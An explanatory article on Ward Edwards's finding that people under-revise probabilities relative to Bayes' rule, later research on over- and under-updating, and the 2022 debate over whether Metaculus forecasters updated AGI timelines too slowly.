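# Conservatism in belief updating: Ward Edwards's finding and the debate over forecasts of AI progress

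## What Edwards found in the 1960s

In the psychology of judgment, conservatism means revising a probability in the right direction but by less than the evidence requires. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, gave the word this sense in the 1960s. In his experiments, people saw evidence piece by piece and kept stating how probable they now thought each explanation of it was. Edwards compared their answers with Bayes' rule, the theorem for calculating how much evidence should change a belief, and found that people nearly always changed their estimates too little. Psychologists have since argued about when this holds, and some later found people who revise too much. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence now have the same argument, accusing one another of reacting too little or too much to the news.

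In that setting, "conservatism" means revising a forecast too little in response to new evidence, but it is easy to misread as a description of the forecast itself. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a long way off may be revising correctly. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, and then a disappointing result comes out that is twice as probable if AI will miss the date as if it will meet it. Bayes' rule lowers the 80% to about 67%. A person who lowers it only to 78% is conservative in Edwards's sense, even though they still expect AI to reach the milestone by 2030.

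### Bayes' rule and the bookbag

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, so that 80% against 20% is 4:1. In this form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those a person holds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those the person should hold after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. Because the rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, evidence that turns odds of 1:1 into 2:1 also turns 100:1 into 200:1. This mathematics was already established when psychologists learned of it. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information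 Processing*, dated its arrival in psychology to the early 1960s and credited tutoring by the statistician L. J. Savage.

Edwards's best-known illustration uses two bags of poker chips. One holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, the other 300 red and 700 blue. A coin flip decides which bag to use. Someone draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets 8 reds and 4 blues. What is the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

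Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the red bag as from the blue one, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. The four blues therefore cancel four of the reds, leaving four reds. Bogomolny calculates the likelihood ratio in *Bayesian Odds* as (7/3)^4, or about 29.6. The coin made the prior odds 1:1, so the posterior odds are 29.6:1, a probability of about 97%. People typically estimate between 70 and 80%.

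One number can express the size of the shortfall. Suppose that a person in effect raises the likelihood ratio to some power c before multiplying:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^c

This power, c, is the evidence weight. A value of 1 is Bayesian, below 1 is conservative, and above 1 is over-updating. An answer of 75% is odds of 3:1, so c = log 3 / log 29.6, or about 0.32. An answer of 70% is odds of 7:3, which a surplus of one red chip would justify. The sample had a surplus of four, so c is 1/4.

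Edwards (2013) summarized the experiments in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a 1968 essay that the publisher put online in 2013. He wrote that people needed two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as they should have after one, which corresponds to values of c between a half and a fifth. He also stressed that people's revisions were usually proportional to the correct ones. Without that regularity, a single exponent would describe anyone's behavior poorly.

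### From radar screens to poker chips

The first large experiment, reported in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (Phillips, Hays and Edwards, 1966), was more complicated. Students watched dots appear in the twelve sectors of a make-believe radar screen and judged which of four states of the world was producing them. A display gave them the probability of each kind of dot under each state, so they had all the numbers they needed to apply Bayes' rule. When the rule gave 95%, they said 50 to 75%, and when it gave 1%, they might say 15%.

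That task was complicated, and Edwards suspected that the conservatism might be an artifact of it. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reported several attempts to find such an artifact. One possibility was that the dots had matched none of the patterns the students expected, and another was that working step by step from their own previous answers had held them back. Neither turned out to matter. Subjects were still conservative in an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale, even though they supplied their own figures for how probable the data were under each hypothesis.

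So Edwards and Lawrence Phillips, then a doctoral student, simplified the problem to one about bags of chips. The shortfall shrank somewhat but did not disappear. Even when people saw 25 more chips of one color than of the other, which justified a probability above 99.99%, they gave only 80 to 90%.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, then ran three experiments to see what the shortfall depended on. The first varied the prior probabilities, the number of chips and how lopsided the bags were. Conservatism did not change with the prior or as chips accumulated, but people were less conservative when each chip revealed less about the bag. The second experiment paid people for accuracy under different schemes. Payment helped them learn and made their estimates more alike. A linear scheme brought the average closest to Bayes' rule, but it is formally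 the wrong scheme because it rewards overstatement, and many people did overstate. The third experiment varied the form of the answer, and people came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale.

The diagnostic-value result changes what the finding is. Phillips and Edwards's values of c for the twelve people who used the logarithmic scale appear below, along with what they imply about a single chip.

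| Share of the main color in the bag | Correct multiplier of the odds per chip | Evidence weight c | Multiplier people in effect used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 1.42 | about 1.33 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.52 | about 1.55 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 0.32 | about 1.74 |

From the top row to the bottom, the true strength of a chip as evidence grows more than fourfold, while people's response to it grows by less than a third. Because people treated weak and strong chips nearly alike, they gave too little weight to strong evidence and, with the 55% bags, too much to weak evidence. Edwards knew that estimates could be too extreme, but he regarded this as an exception that occurred only when the data were close to worthless. The exception was there from the start, however, so "people under-update" never fully described the results.

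### Letting a computer do the multiplying

The United States Air Force sponsored Edwards's work and wanted to know how well a commander can interpret a stream of ambiguous reports. If people judge single reports tolerably well but lose information when they combine them, the remedy is to have experts estimate a likelihood ratio for each report and have a computer multiply the ratios. Edwards called this probabilistic information processing, or PIP.

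Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, described an elaborate test of it. The team invented a political history of the world up to 1975, spent about ten hours teaching it to students, examined them on it and kept the best scorers. These 34 people worked through 18 scenarios of 60 items each. The items were radar readings, satellite reports and other intelligence, such as a report that two squadrons of submarines were leaving Vladivostok, probably on exercise. After each item, the subjects weighed five possible wars against continued peace. Every scenario started at odds of 5:1 for peace.

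The PIP group judged only how much more probable each item of evidence was under a given war than under peace. The other three groups had to combine the evidence in their heads. The POP group kept a running estimate of the odds, the PUP group stated probabilities, and the PEP group named a fair price for insurance against each war, which was the team's best imitation of how commanders worked.

All four groups agreed well about which side the evidence favored, but not about how strongly. When PIP gave odds of 99:1 for a war, POP gave 4.0:1, PEP 1.9:1 and PUP 4.6:1. When PIP gave 99:1 for peace, the other groups gave 11.9:1, 6.6:1 and 7.7:1. These figures come from lines fitted through all the scenarios. Edwards had hoped for an advantage of 10 or 20 percent, but PIP's advantage over the nearest competitor was more than 100 percent.

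The experiment doesn't show that 99:1 was right and 4:1 was conservative. Nobody can calculate how much more probable those submarines are on the eve of a war, so the scenarios had no objectively correct odds. PIP's odds might have been accurate or too extreme, and Edwards said plainly that the data could not show which groups were biased. The data do show that the same kind of people, reading the same reports, arrived at very different odds depending on whether they combined the evidence themselves.

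In a smaller follow-up with eleven of the subjects, people who could see the running total produced by their likelihood-ratio estimates reached markedly less extreme conclusions than people who could not. Edwards thought that those who saw the total were partly steering it to where they wanted it, instead of judging the item in front of them.

### The letter-pair experiment

Phillips's dissertation, which Edwards printed in the same 1966 report, provided the correct answers that had been missing. The subjects were six editors of the university's student newspaper. A computer had counted how often each of 30 letter pairs began and ended words in each editor's own editorials. "Th", for instance, was about twelve times as common at the beginning as at the end. Phillips therefore knew the true likelihood ratios, while the editors had only a feel for them. This put the editors in a position closer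 to that of someone judging real evidence than to that of a subject who is told what a bag contains.

Phillips first asked the editors to estimate the ratio for each pair. They then saw sequences of ten pairs, each sequence drawn from an imaginary bag of word beginnings or one of word endings, and stated the odds on which bag it came from. Afterwards they estimated the ratios again.

The editors were very conservative. Their final odds were about a twentieth of the correct odds for sequences from the beginnings bag, and less than a thousandth for sequences from the endings bag. Part of the error came from judging single pairs. The editors' estimates correlated only moderately with the true ratios (0.60 on the second attempt), and five of the six editors underestimated how informative the pairs were. Another part came from combining the estimates. After Phillips corrected the editors' estimates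 for a constant lean toward "beginning", applying Bayes' rule to them gave odds between the editors' stated odds and the correct odds. Without the correction, multiplying ten estimates compounded the lean, so that one set of machine-combined odds favored the wrong bag and another overshot the correct answer.

The editors seemed to wait for a few well-known letter pairs, chiefly "th" and "he", and treated most other pairs as almost uninformative, though together those pairs carried a good deal of information. The same six men had been much closer to Bayes' rule in a warm-up with poker chips, where their average c ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 and one man over-updated with every kind of bag. The evidence weight looks much more like a property of a person doing a particular task than a fixed trait.

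### Three explanations

By the end of the decade, researchers had three explanations for why people updated their beliefs too little. Du Charme (1969) presented all three together in a Michigan dissertation, *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*.

On the first account, people underestimate the strength of each piece of evidence, such as a chip or a letter pair, but combine their mistaken likelihood ratios correctly. Several experimenters had supported this account by finding that people's posterior probabilities were quite consistent with their own beliefs about how probable various samples were, and that those beliefs spread probability too evenly across the samples. Edwards objected that the experimenters had asked about whole samples rather than single items, so the subjects had already combined some of the evidence before their beliefs were measured.

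Edwards favored the second account, misaggregation, and in the 1968 essay called it "probably the major" cause. On this account, people understand what each item of evidence means but fail to combine the items. The support came from the PIP result and several similar ones, in medical as well as military settings, in which a computer working from people's own likelihood ratios did better than the people did.

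Du Charme was not satisfied with either explanation. Misjudging or miscombining evidence doesn't explain why the errors should run toward caution, since bad arithmetic could just as easily make revisions too large. Du Charme proposed a third explanation, that people process the evidence well enough but are reluctant to state extreme numbers. In a test of this idea, 26 students saw heights drawn from a population of either men or women and gave odds on which it was. Their revisions were close to perfect up to odds of about 10:1 in either direction and too small beyond that. Revisions also fell short after a single very telling height, even though the prior odds were even and there was nothing to combine it with. Reluctance to state extreme numbers also explains PIP's success without any misaggregation, since people who judge items one at a time rarely have to give a large number, and the computer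 calculates the final odds however extreme they are.

An aversion to large numbers can't fully explain the conservatism either. When Du Charme started the students at 100:1, they revised well until nearly 1,000:1, so the range in which they revised well had shifted with the starting point. Du Charme left open whether people resist extreme numbers or large accumulations of evidence. Edwards had also tested whether people avoid the ends of a scale that stops at 0 and 1. Having them answer in odds, which have no upper limit, reduced conservatism but left plenty of it. This evidence made misaggregation a reasonable favorite in 1968 but didn't establish it.

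### Conservative compared with what?

All of these measurements depend on calculating how far people should have moved, which requires agreement on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Phillips acknowledged in the 1966 report that a finding of conservatism is only as good as the likelihoods behind it, and that, in a phrase borrowed from Edwards, Savage and a colleague, "some models are more public than others." Everyone accepts the arithmetic of drawing chips from a bag, but when another group built a task around guessing the target of enemy bombs, the subjects adopted a simpler model of the bombing than the experimenters had intended, and judging likelihoods separately did slightly worse than judging the answer directly.

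Edwards explained in the 1971 article that multiplying likelihood ratios gives each item of evidence its full weight only if the items are conditionally independent. This means that once the true hypothesis is known, learning one item would not change the probability of the other. For example, Russia canceling all army leave and recalling its diplomats tend to go together, but if a coming war is what links them, both count in full. If two reports trace back to the same rumor, multiplying their ratios counts the rumor twice. A person who correctly declines to multiply them will look conservative to an experimenter who has assumed independence.

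Edwards could compare people's estimates with the correct answer because he knew the mix of chips in each bag. Nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for AI news, so forecasts of AI progress can't be checked the same way. Checking them against what eventually happens is an imperfect substitute, as Edwards showed with another pair of bags, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Suppose a coin flip picks the mostly red bag, but the first six chips drawn happen to be five blues and a red. One person now gives the red bag a 45% chance, another gives it 5%, and Bayes' rule gives it 3%. The person who said 45% is closer to the truth despite having used the evidence much less well.

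## Challenges to the finding, from the 1970s to the 2020s

Winkler and Murphy (1973), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, challenged Edwards's finding by arguing that people can look conservative while reasoning quite well. Few subjects had ever dealt with evidence as simple as random draws from a known bag, so they may have treated the chips like everyday evidence, which is often repetitive, unreliable or weak. Habits that suit such evidence would lead people to revise their estimates too little in the laboratory.

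### Evidence that repeats itself

Suppose a newspaper would print a certain report with probability 60% if a hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 3. A second newspaper with the same probabilities also prints it. If the two papers work independently, the chance that both print it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false. The combined likelihood ratio is 9, so even prior odds become 9:1, or a 90% probability that the hypothesis is true.

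Now suppose the second paper copies the first. Once the first is out, the second is certain to follow whether or not the hypothesis is true. The chance of seeing both is therefore still 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. The combined ratio is still 3, so the right answer is 3:1, or 75%.

Someone who answers 75% when the reports are independent has counted two items as one, which gives an evidence weight c of 1/2. Counting five items as one gives a c of 1/5. Edwards reported a range between these two values, so people who habitually assume that items of evidence repeat each other could produce his figures even if they combine evidence correctly. People can also make the opposite mistake and neglect the dependence between items. Edwards described a photo interpreter who thinks a blob is a tank, an analyst who concludes that the enemy is moving tanks, and a senior analyst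 who warns of an imminent attack. He expected this neglect to make such chains end in overconfidence.

Winkler and Murphy could point to experiments in which more lifelike tasks reduced or removed conservatism. When people judged from heights whether a population was male or female, they were only about half as conservative as with chips. One suggested explanation for conservatism was that people expect the world to change while they watch it, and so discount what they have already seen. An experiment by Chinnis and Peterson appeared to refute this, but Winkler and Murphy thought its setting too artificial to settle the matter. Their own proposal is also hard to test, because realistic settings have no agreed right answer to compare people's judgments with.

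Redundancy also doesn't explain two results. Du Charme's students under-updated after a single very telling height, which had no earlier evidence to repeat. And discounting repeated evidence should shrink every revision, yet Phillips and Edwards's subjects over-updated with the 55% bags. Winkler and Murphy's remark that everyday evidence is mostly weak explains both results better. They quoted the psychologist David Schum, who had repeatedly found people most conservative with very strong evidence and "excessive in their revisions" with weak evidence. Someone who expects all evidence to be of middling strength would make both errors.

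### Distrust of the experimenter

Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010) offered another defense of the subjects in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*. The draws in the classic experiments were often not random, because the experimenter could tell the chips apart by touch and pick the color the plan required. Even participants who didn't suspect this would have given the chips slightly less weight as evidence if they didn't fully trust the experimenter's word.

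They simulated a participant who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but thinks the experimenter reports the color of a random draw correctly only 60% of the time. With the 70% bags, this participant expects a report of "red" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 if the bag is mostly red, and 0.46 if it is mostly blue. The likelihood ratio of a red chip falls from 2.33 to 1.17, which makes c about 0.19. With the 60% bags, c is about 0.20. As in Phillips and Edwards's results, conservatism is greater with the more lopsided bags and stays constant as chips accumulate.

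But the resemblance is loose. Under the same assumptions, c falls only from 0.20 with 55% bags to 0.16 with 85% bags, while among Phillips and Edwards's subjects it fell from 1.42 to 0.32. Distrust can't raise c above 1, so it can't explain the over-updating either. Corner and colleagues acknowledged that the idea still needed an experimental test, and suggested letting participants draw the chips themselves.

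A newer theory suggests a way to tell distrust apart from other errors. Under Bayes' rule, only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, showed that for someone who doubts the stated likelihoods, their absolute size matters too, because a very rare event, such as a work acquaintance emailing to ask for money, suggests that something else is going on. Suppose a person puts 90% trust in the stated likelihoods and otherwise expects the signal 10% of the time under either hypothesis. If the stated likelihoods are 60% and 20%, the person updates as if their ratio were about 2.9. If they are 0.6% and 0.2%, the person updates as if it were only 1.3, although the stated ratio is 3 in both cases. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not fully confident in the evidence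 as described. These subjects didn't necessarily suspect anyone, since inattention or confusing wording can have a similar effect.

### Judging by resemblance

In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people are not Bayesians at all, not even cautious ones. They proposed that people instead judge a hypothesis by how closely the evidence resembles what that hypothesis would typically produce, a shortcut they called representativeness. If they were right, conservatism in bookbag tasks results from this shortcut rather than from a weakened version of the correct calculation, and the same shortcut can produce answers that are too extreme in other tasks.

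Resemblance leaves out the prior odds, for one thing. The economist David Grether provided a way to measure this in 1980, by giving the prior odds an exponent of their own:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Base-rate neglect means that d is below 1. For example, a project might have a 20% chance of success, or prior odds of 1:4, and be given a test that is right 80% of the time. If the test comes back positive, the likelihood ratio is 4.

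| Person | c | d | Probability of success after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Base-rate neglect only | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Conservatism only | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The last person gets the right answer by making two errors that cancel. Psychologists can therefore learn little about c from one posterior probability unless they know how the person treats the prior. The problem disappears when the prior odds are even, because 1 raised to any power is 1. For the same reason, a bookbag experiment that starts with a fair coin flip can't detect base-rate neglect.

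Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, summarize the literature by saying that base-rate neglect causes over-updating, conservatism causes under-updating, and the stronger of the two determines the net effect. That is true when the evidence goes against the prior, as in the table. When the evidence agrees with the prior, base-rate neglect also causes under-updating. If the project had started at 80%, the positive test should have raised it to 94%, but someone with a d of 0.5 and a c of 1 would reach only 89%.

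In their own experiment, people saw a grid of 100 black and white squares and learned about the color of one square from a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The share of white squares gave the prior probability that the square was white. Some grids appeared for a quarter of a second, and others stayed for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares. After the longer look, people were more confident of the prior, gave it more weight and under-updated more. A Bayesian's average answer would not depend on that confidence. But everyone did the quick grids first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

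Judging by resemblance also ignores the amount of evidence. Suppose a bag is either 60% red or 60% blue. Three reds in three draws give a surplus of three reds, and so do 18 reds in 33 draws. Both samples justify a 77% probability that the bag is mostly red, but the first looks far more like a sample from a mostly red bag. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Tversky generalized this contrast by distinguishing the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is, which depends partly on sample size. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. People attend mostly to strength, so they tend to be overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

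### Where over-updating turns into under-updating

Most bookbag experiments gave people fairly strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed that in a large survey of the literature, no experiment that showed people a single chip had used bags less lopsided than 60:40. They suspected that with bags closer to 50:50, people would update too much rather than too little.

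Their model assumes that people know which way a piece of evidence points but not how strong it is. They form a rough estimate of its strength, know that the estimate is rough, and so shade it toward the strength they would expect of a typical piece of evidence. On average, this makes weak evidence seem too strong and strong evidence too weak. Let S be the true strength, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the version of the model they fitted to data, average perceived strength is k × S^β, with β between 0 and 1. Dividing by S gives the evidence weight:

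c = k × S^(β − 1)

The weight falls as evidence gets stronger, and it passes through 1 at some point in between.

The first experiment, in March 2021, showed 500 people online a green deck and a purple deck, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact calculation difficult, and likelihood ratios ran from about 1.02 to 20. People mostly revised in the right direction, and when the card carried no information, 96% answered exactly 50%. The fitted values were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β. Starting from 50%, those values imply the following:

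| Likelihood ratio of the card | Correct probability | Evidence weight c | Probability implied by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 1.8 | 52.2% |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 1.3 | 56.0% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.81 | 76% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

People switched from over-updating to under-updating when 64% of a deck was of one suit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The errors below that point are much smaller than the errors above it. Someone who treats a very weak card as twice as strong as it is will be wrong by only about a percentage point, so over-updating on weak evidence leads to large errors only if weak evidence keeps coming.

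A second experiment, with another 500 people in March 2024, also varied the prior. The switch came at 68%, a ratio of about 2.1. Augenblick and colleagues estimated Grether's d at between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the method. Base-rate neglect was therefore slight, and allowing for it barely changed the result.

Card decks are artificial, so the third experiment asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of a hypothetical professional game as they learned of baskets made and missed. The benchmark was a calculator based on past games. A basket is much stronger evidence late in a game than early on, and the fans knew this but adjusted for it too little. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it, switching from over-updating to under-updating in the third quarter. The fitted curve puts that switch at a likelihood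 ratio of only about 1.2. A lower switching point than in the card experiments fits the model, because evidence in basketball is weaker, but the difference also means that no fixed ratio separates over-updating from under-updating. Augenblick and colleagues explain only loosely how people form their idea of how strong evidence typically is.

The remaining evidence comes from markets, where prices imply probabilities but the correct probabilities are unknown. Augenblick and colleagues therefore compared how much the implied probabilities moved with how much uncertainty fell. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. If a probability goes from 50% to 53% and back, its movement is 0.0018 but uncertainty has not fallen, so a market that does this regularly is overreacting.

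They applied the test to over 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to options on the S&P 500 stock index from 1996 to 2018. Prices moved more than they should have early in games and months before the options expired, and generally moved too little toward the end. The change came around the end of the third quarter in basketball, close to where it came for the fans, and about ten days before expiry in the options. The pattern fits the experiments well, but it is weaker evidence because time remaining is a proxy for the strength of the news, prices reflect more than beliefs, and base-rate neglect can also produce excess movement.

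One result still fits part of Edwards's explanation. In the first experiment, people reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky had found. The shortfall was about the same whether the evidence was strong or weak. People therefore seem to have trouble combining evidence as well as judging its strength.

### The same evidence, two questions

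In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) asked people two different questions about the same evidence. Participants saw one month's stock price growth for an imaginary firm. Growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones, with random variation around both averages. In one part of the experiment, participants gave the probability that the firm was good. In another, the same participants saw the same figure and forecast the next month's growth. Both questions have the same numerical answer, because a firm with a 70% chance of being good has an expected growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

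When participants judged the firm, 61% of answers under-reacted and 24% over-reacted. When they forecast its growth, 40% under-reacted and 54% over-reacted. Showing people their own probabilities while they made the forecasts had little effect, so difficulty with the extra step doesn't seem to explain the gap. Participants used different shortcuts in the two tasks. In judging the firm, 30% of answers repeated the prior. In forecasting, 20% of answers were exactly 100 or 0, as if the firm's type were certain, and another 12% repeated the growth figure just shown. Excluding all these answers shrinks the gap substantially.

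An average c can therefore hide a mix of people who ignore the evidence and people who take it at face value. The result also makes it risky to apply the bookbag finding directly to forecasts of AI, because most forecasting questions are about a future outcome, while a bookbag question is about a hidden state.

### More than two possibilities

Nearly all of these tasks offered two hypotheses. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of hypotheses from 2 to 11. With two equally likely bags, people generally under-reacted, as usual. With three, most over-reacted at every signal strength tested. Over-reaction kept growing as the number of bags rose to 11.

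They attribute this to limited attention. Suppose an asset may be any of five types, with a 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70% chance of rising in price, all equally likely at first. After the price rises once, the 70% type should have a probability of 28%, only slightly higher than the 60% type's 24%. But people can't keep all five types in mind, so they concentrate on the one that best fits the news and give it too much probability. With only two types, they neglect less, and imprecise processing of the evidence, which makes them under-react, has the larger effect.

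When one of two bags was more likely from the start, people over-reacted to chips that pointed to the other bag and under-reacted to chips that confirmed what they expected. So even with two hypotheses, fairly strong evidence can produce over-reaction if it is unexpected. Stronger signals still produced less over-reaction than weaker ones, which agrees with Augenblick and colleagues, but the switching point changes. Ba and colleagues measured over-reaction by how far people's average expectation moved across all the bags, so their results don't translate directly into values of c.

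Augenblick and colleagues also assume that people have noticed the evidence, which an experiment ensures by showing one card on the screen and asking about it. They acknowledge that outside the laboratory, people may ignore very weak evidence altogether and so under-update on it rather than over-update.

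## Whether steady drift shows slow updating: the Metaculus dispute from 2022

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast the answers to public questions. The main figure it shows for each question is the community prediction, which is the median forecast. Two of the questions ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly a single AI system that can handle the range of tasks a person can. In 2022 the median dates became much earlier, which started an argument over whether the forecasters had been updating too slowly.

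### The fall and the charge

The easier of the two questions, on "weakly general AI", requires one system that can do several things, such as solving SAT math problems and exploring every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In early 2020 the median date was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It later fell to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. Some of the drop was very quick. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*, a blog post of April 19, 2022, reported a date of 2033, then added an update to 2029. One participant in the argument described a fall from 2052 to 2035, presumably on the harder question.

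Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, had expected AGI well before 2050. On Facebook he wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", having made the same update years earlier so that their own beliefs could then follow a random walk. He also wondered whether Metaculus would give saner answers if it predicted its own forecast three years ahead. In effect, he was accusing others of conservatism in Edwards's sense, an evidence weight c below 1. But Yudkowsky didn't cite Edwards in these remarks, and the people who took up the argument spoke of "sluggish" updating, so the ideas are similar but no influence is documented.

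Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky was implying a forecasting record he didn't have. Jotto999 compared this to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never gives a date, and takes credit for every sell-off. Anyone who wants credit as a forecaster needs to register numerical predictions in advance, about events clear enough that people will agree whether they happened, and to make enough predictions to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

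The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky had no such record, but thought the criticism of Metaculus was right. Part of the fall had followed the release of Gato, a DeepMind system that both handled text and played video games. Kokotajlo argued that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, so the forecasters should have moved earlier. But David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, said he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. When Gato did, he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. If other forecasters had the same doubt, Gato was strong evidence about when the question would resolve, even if it was weak evidence about how fast AI was improving.

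Yudkowsky claimed one success because his April remark had implied that the median would move again within three years. A critic answered that most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected a five-year drop at some point in so long a period. The crowd can also move toward Yudkowsky's view without AGI arriving when he expected it.

The history of the median doesn't fit "predictable directions" very well either. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that the date drifted later throughout 2021 before it started moving earlier. Someone who extrapolated the trend at the end of 2021 would have moved their forecast the wrong way.

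### What a Bayesian's forecasts may do

Yudkowsky's view of rational belief comes from a real constraint called the martingale property. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A forecaster who says 60% today but expects, on average, to say 70% next month should say 70% now.

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, pointed out that the property fixes only this average, so a forecaster can expect a small fall most of the time if an occasional large rise balances it. Questions with a deadline usually work this way. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a 0 will come up within ten days.

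The probability of getting at least one 0 in ten rolls, each with a 10% chance of a 0, starts at 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%. After the first roll, it drops to 61.3% if the roll isn't a 0 and jumps to 100% if it is. The forecaster therefore expects a 90% chance of a 3.9-point fall and a 10% chance of a 34.9-point rise, which cancel because 0.9 × 3.9 and 0.1 × 34.9 are both about 3.5. If no 0 ever comes up, which happens 35% of the time, a forecaster who makes no mistakes will forecast 65, 61, 57, 52, 47, 41, 34, 27, 19, 10, 0. Anyone who started at 0 to get ahead of this trend would be badly wrong the other 65% of the time.

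Lewis argued that forecasts drift predictably on many questions besides those with deadlines. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of being reelected president of France. Someone who agreed with that forecast should usually have expected the next piece of news to favor Macron, because it would probably come from a world in which he wins. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected change is zero, but the forecast rises more often than it falls.

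This also undermines the feeling of being ahead of the crowd. Lewis imagined ten questions on which the crowd says 90% and is perfectly calibrated, so nine of the events happen. An overconfident person says 99% on all ten. Nine times out of ten, the crowd moves toward that person as the evidence comes in. But the overconfident person's Brier score is 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180, on a scale from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Lewis thought sluggish updating would instead make later forecasts on a question more underconfident than the first ones. Detecting this takes many resolved questions.

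The AGI questions ask for a date, and drift in the median date is even weaker evidence of slow updating, because the martingale property doesn't apply to a median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2060 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2030, and will soon learn which. The median is now 2060. It has a 60% chance of staying there and a 40% chance of falling to 2030, so its expected value after the news is 2048. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to fall on average without having made an error.

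### How much evidence is a trend?

One commenter on Lewis's post accepted the mathematics but thought Yudkowsky was partly right. The commenter argued that sluggish updating is common among forecasters, and that sluggish forecasters are more likely than good ones to produce a steady trend. The commenter guessed a likelihood ratio of about 2:1 for the Metaculus data, but called the number "really fully made up". With that ratio, someone who starts at even odds should end up 67% confident that the forecasters are sluggish. The argument is sound, but the ratio must depend on the question. When a deadline is approaching and nothing has happened, good forecasters drift too, so the ratio should be close to 1.

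A steady trend can also come from updating too much. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described a person who hears one acquaintance after another announce a new belief. If the same argument persuaded them all, a person who counts each announcement as separate evidence will drift too far. They should then move part of the way back, but if they mistook the trend for slow updating, they would jump further ahead.

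The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a mechanical cause after noticing that a Metaculus forecast about a war fell almost every day. Suppose many people say 80% at the outbreak, and events soon make 10% the right answer. If the old forecasts stay in the pool while a few newcomers say 10% each day, the aggregate will fall slowly, even though everyone who is still paying attention has updated. Metaculus's weighting reduces this effect, but Alexander doubted that the weighting eliminated it.

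### A limit on the size of the change

The martingale property does limit how large a change a person can expect. As Joe Carlsmith put it in a 2023 essay on AI risk, nobody should think there is more than a 1/k chance that their credence in something will later rise k-fold.

To see why, take someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 1% but thinks there is a 20% chance of later giving it 10%. Those futures alone add 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, to the average later credence, and the other futures can't add less than zero. The average is therefore at least 2%, so the person's current probability should be at least 2% too. Someone who starts at 1% should see at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%.

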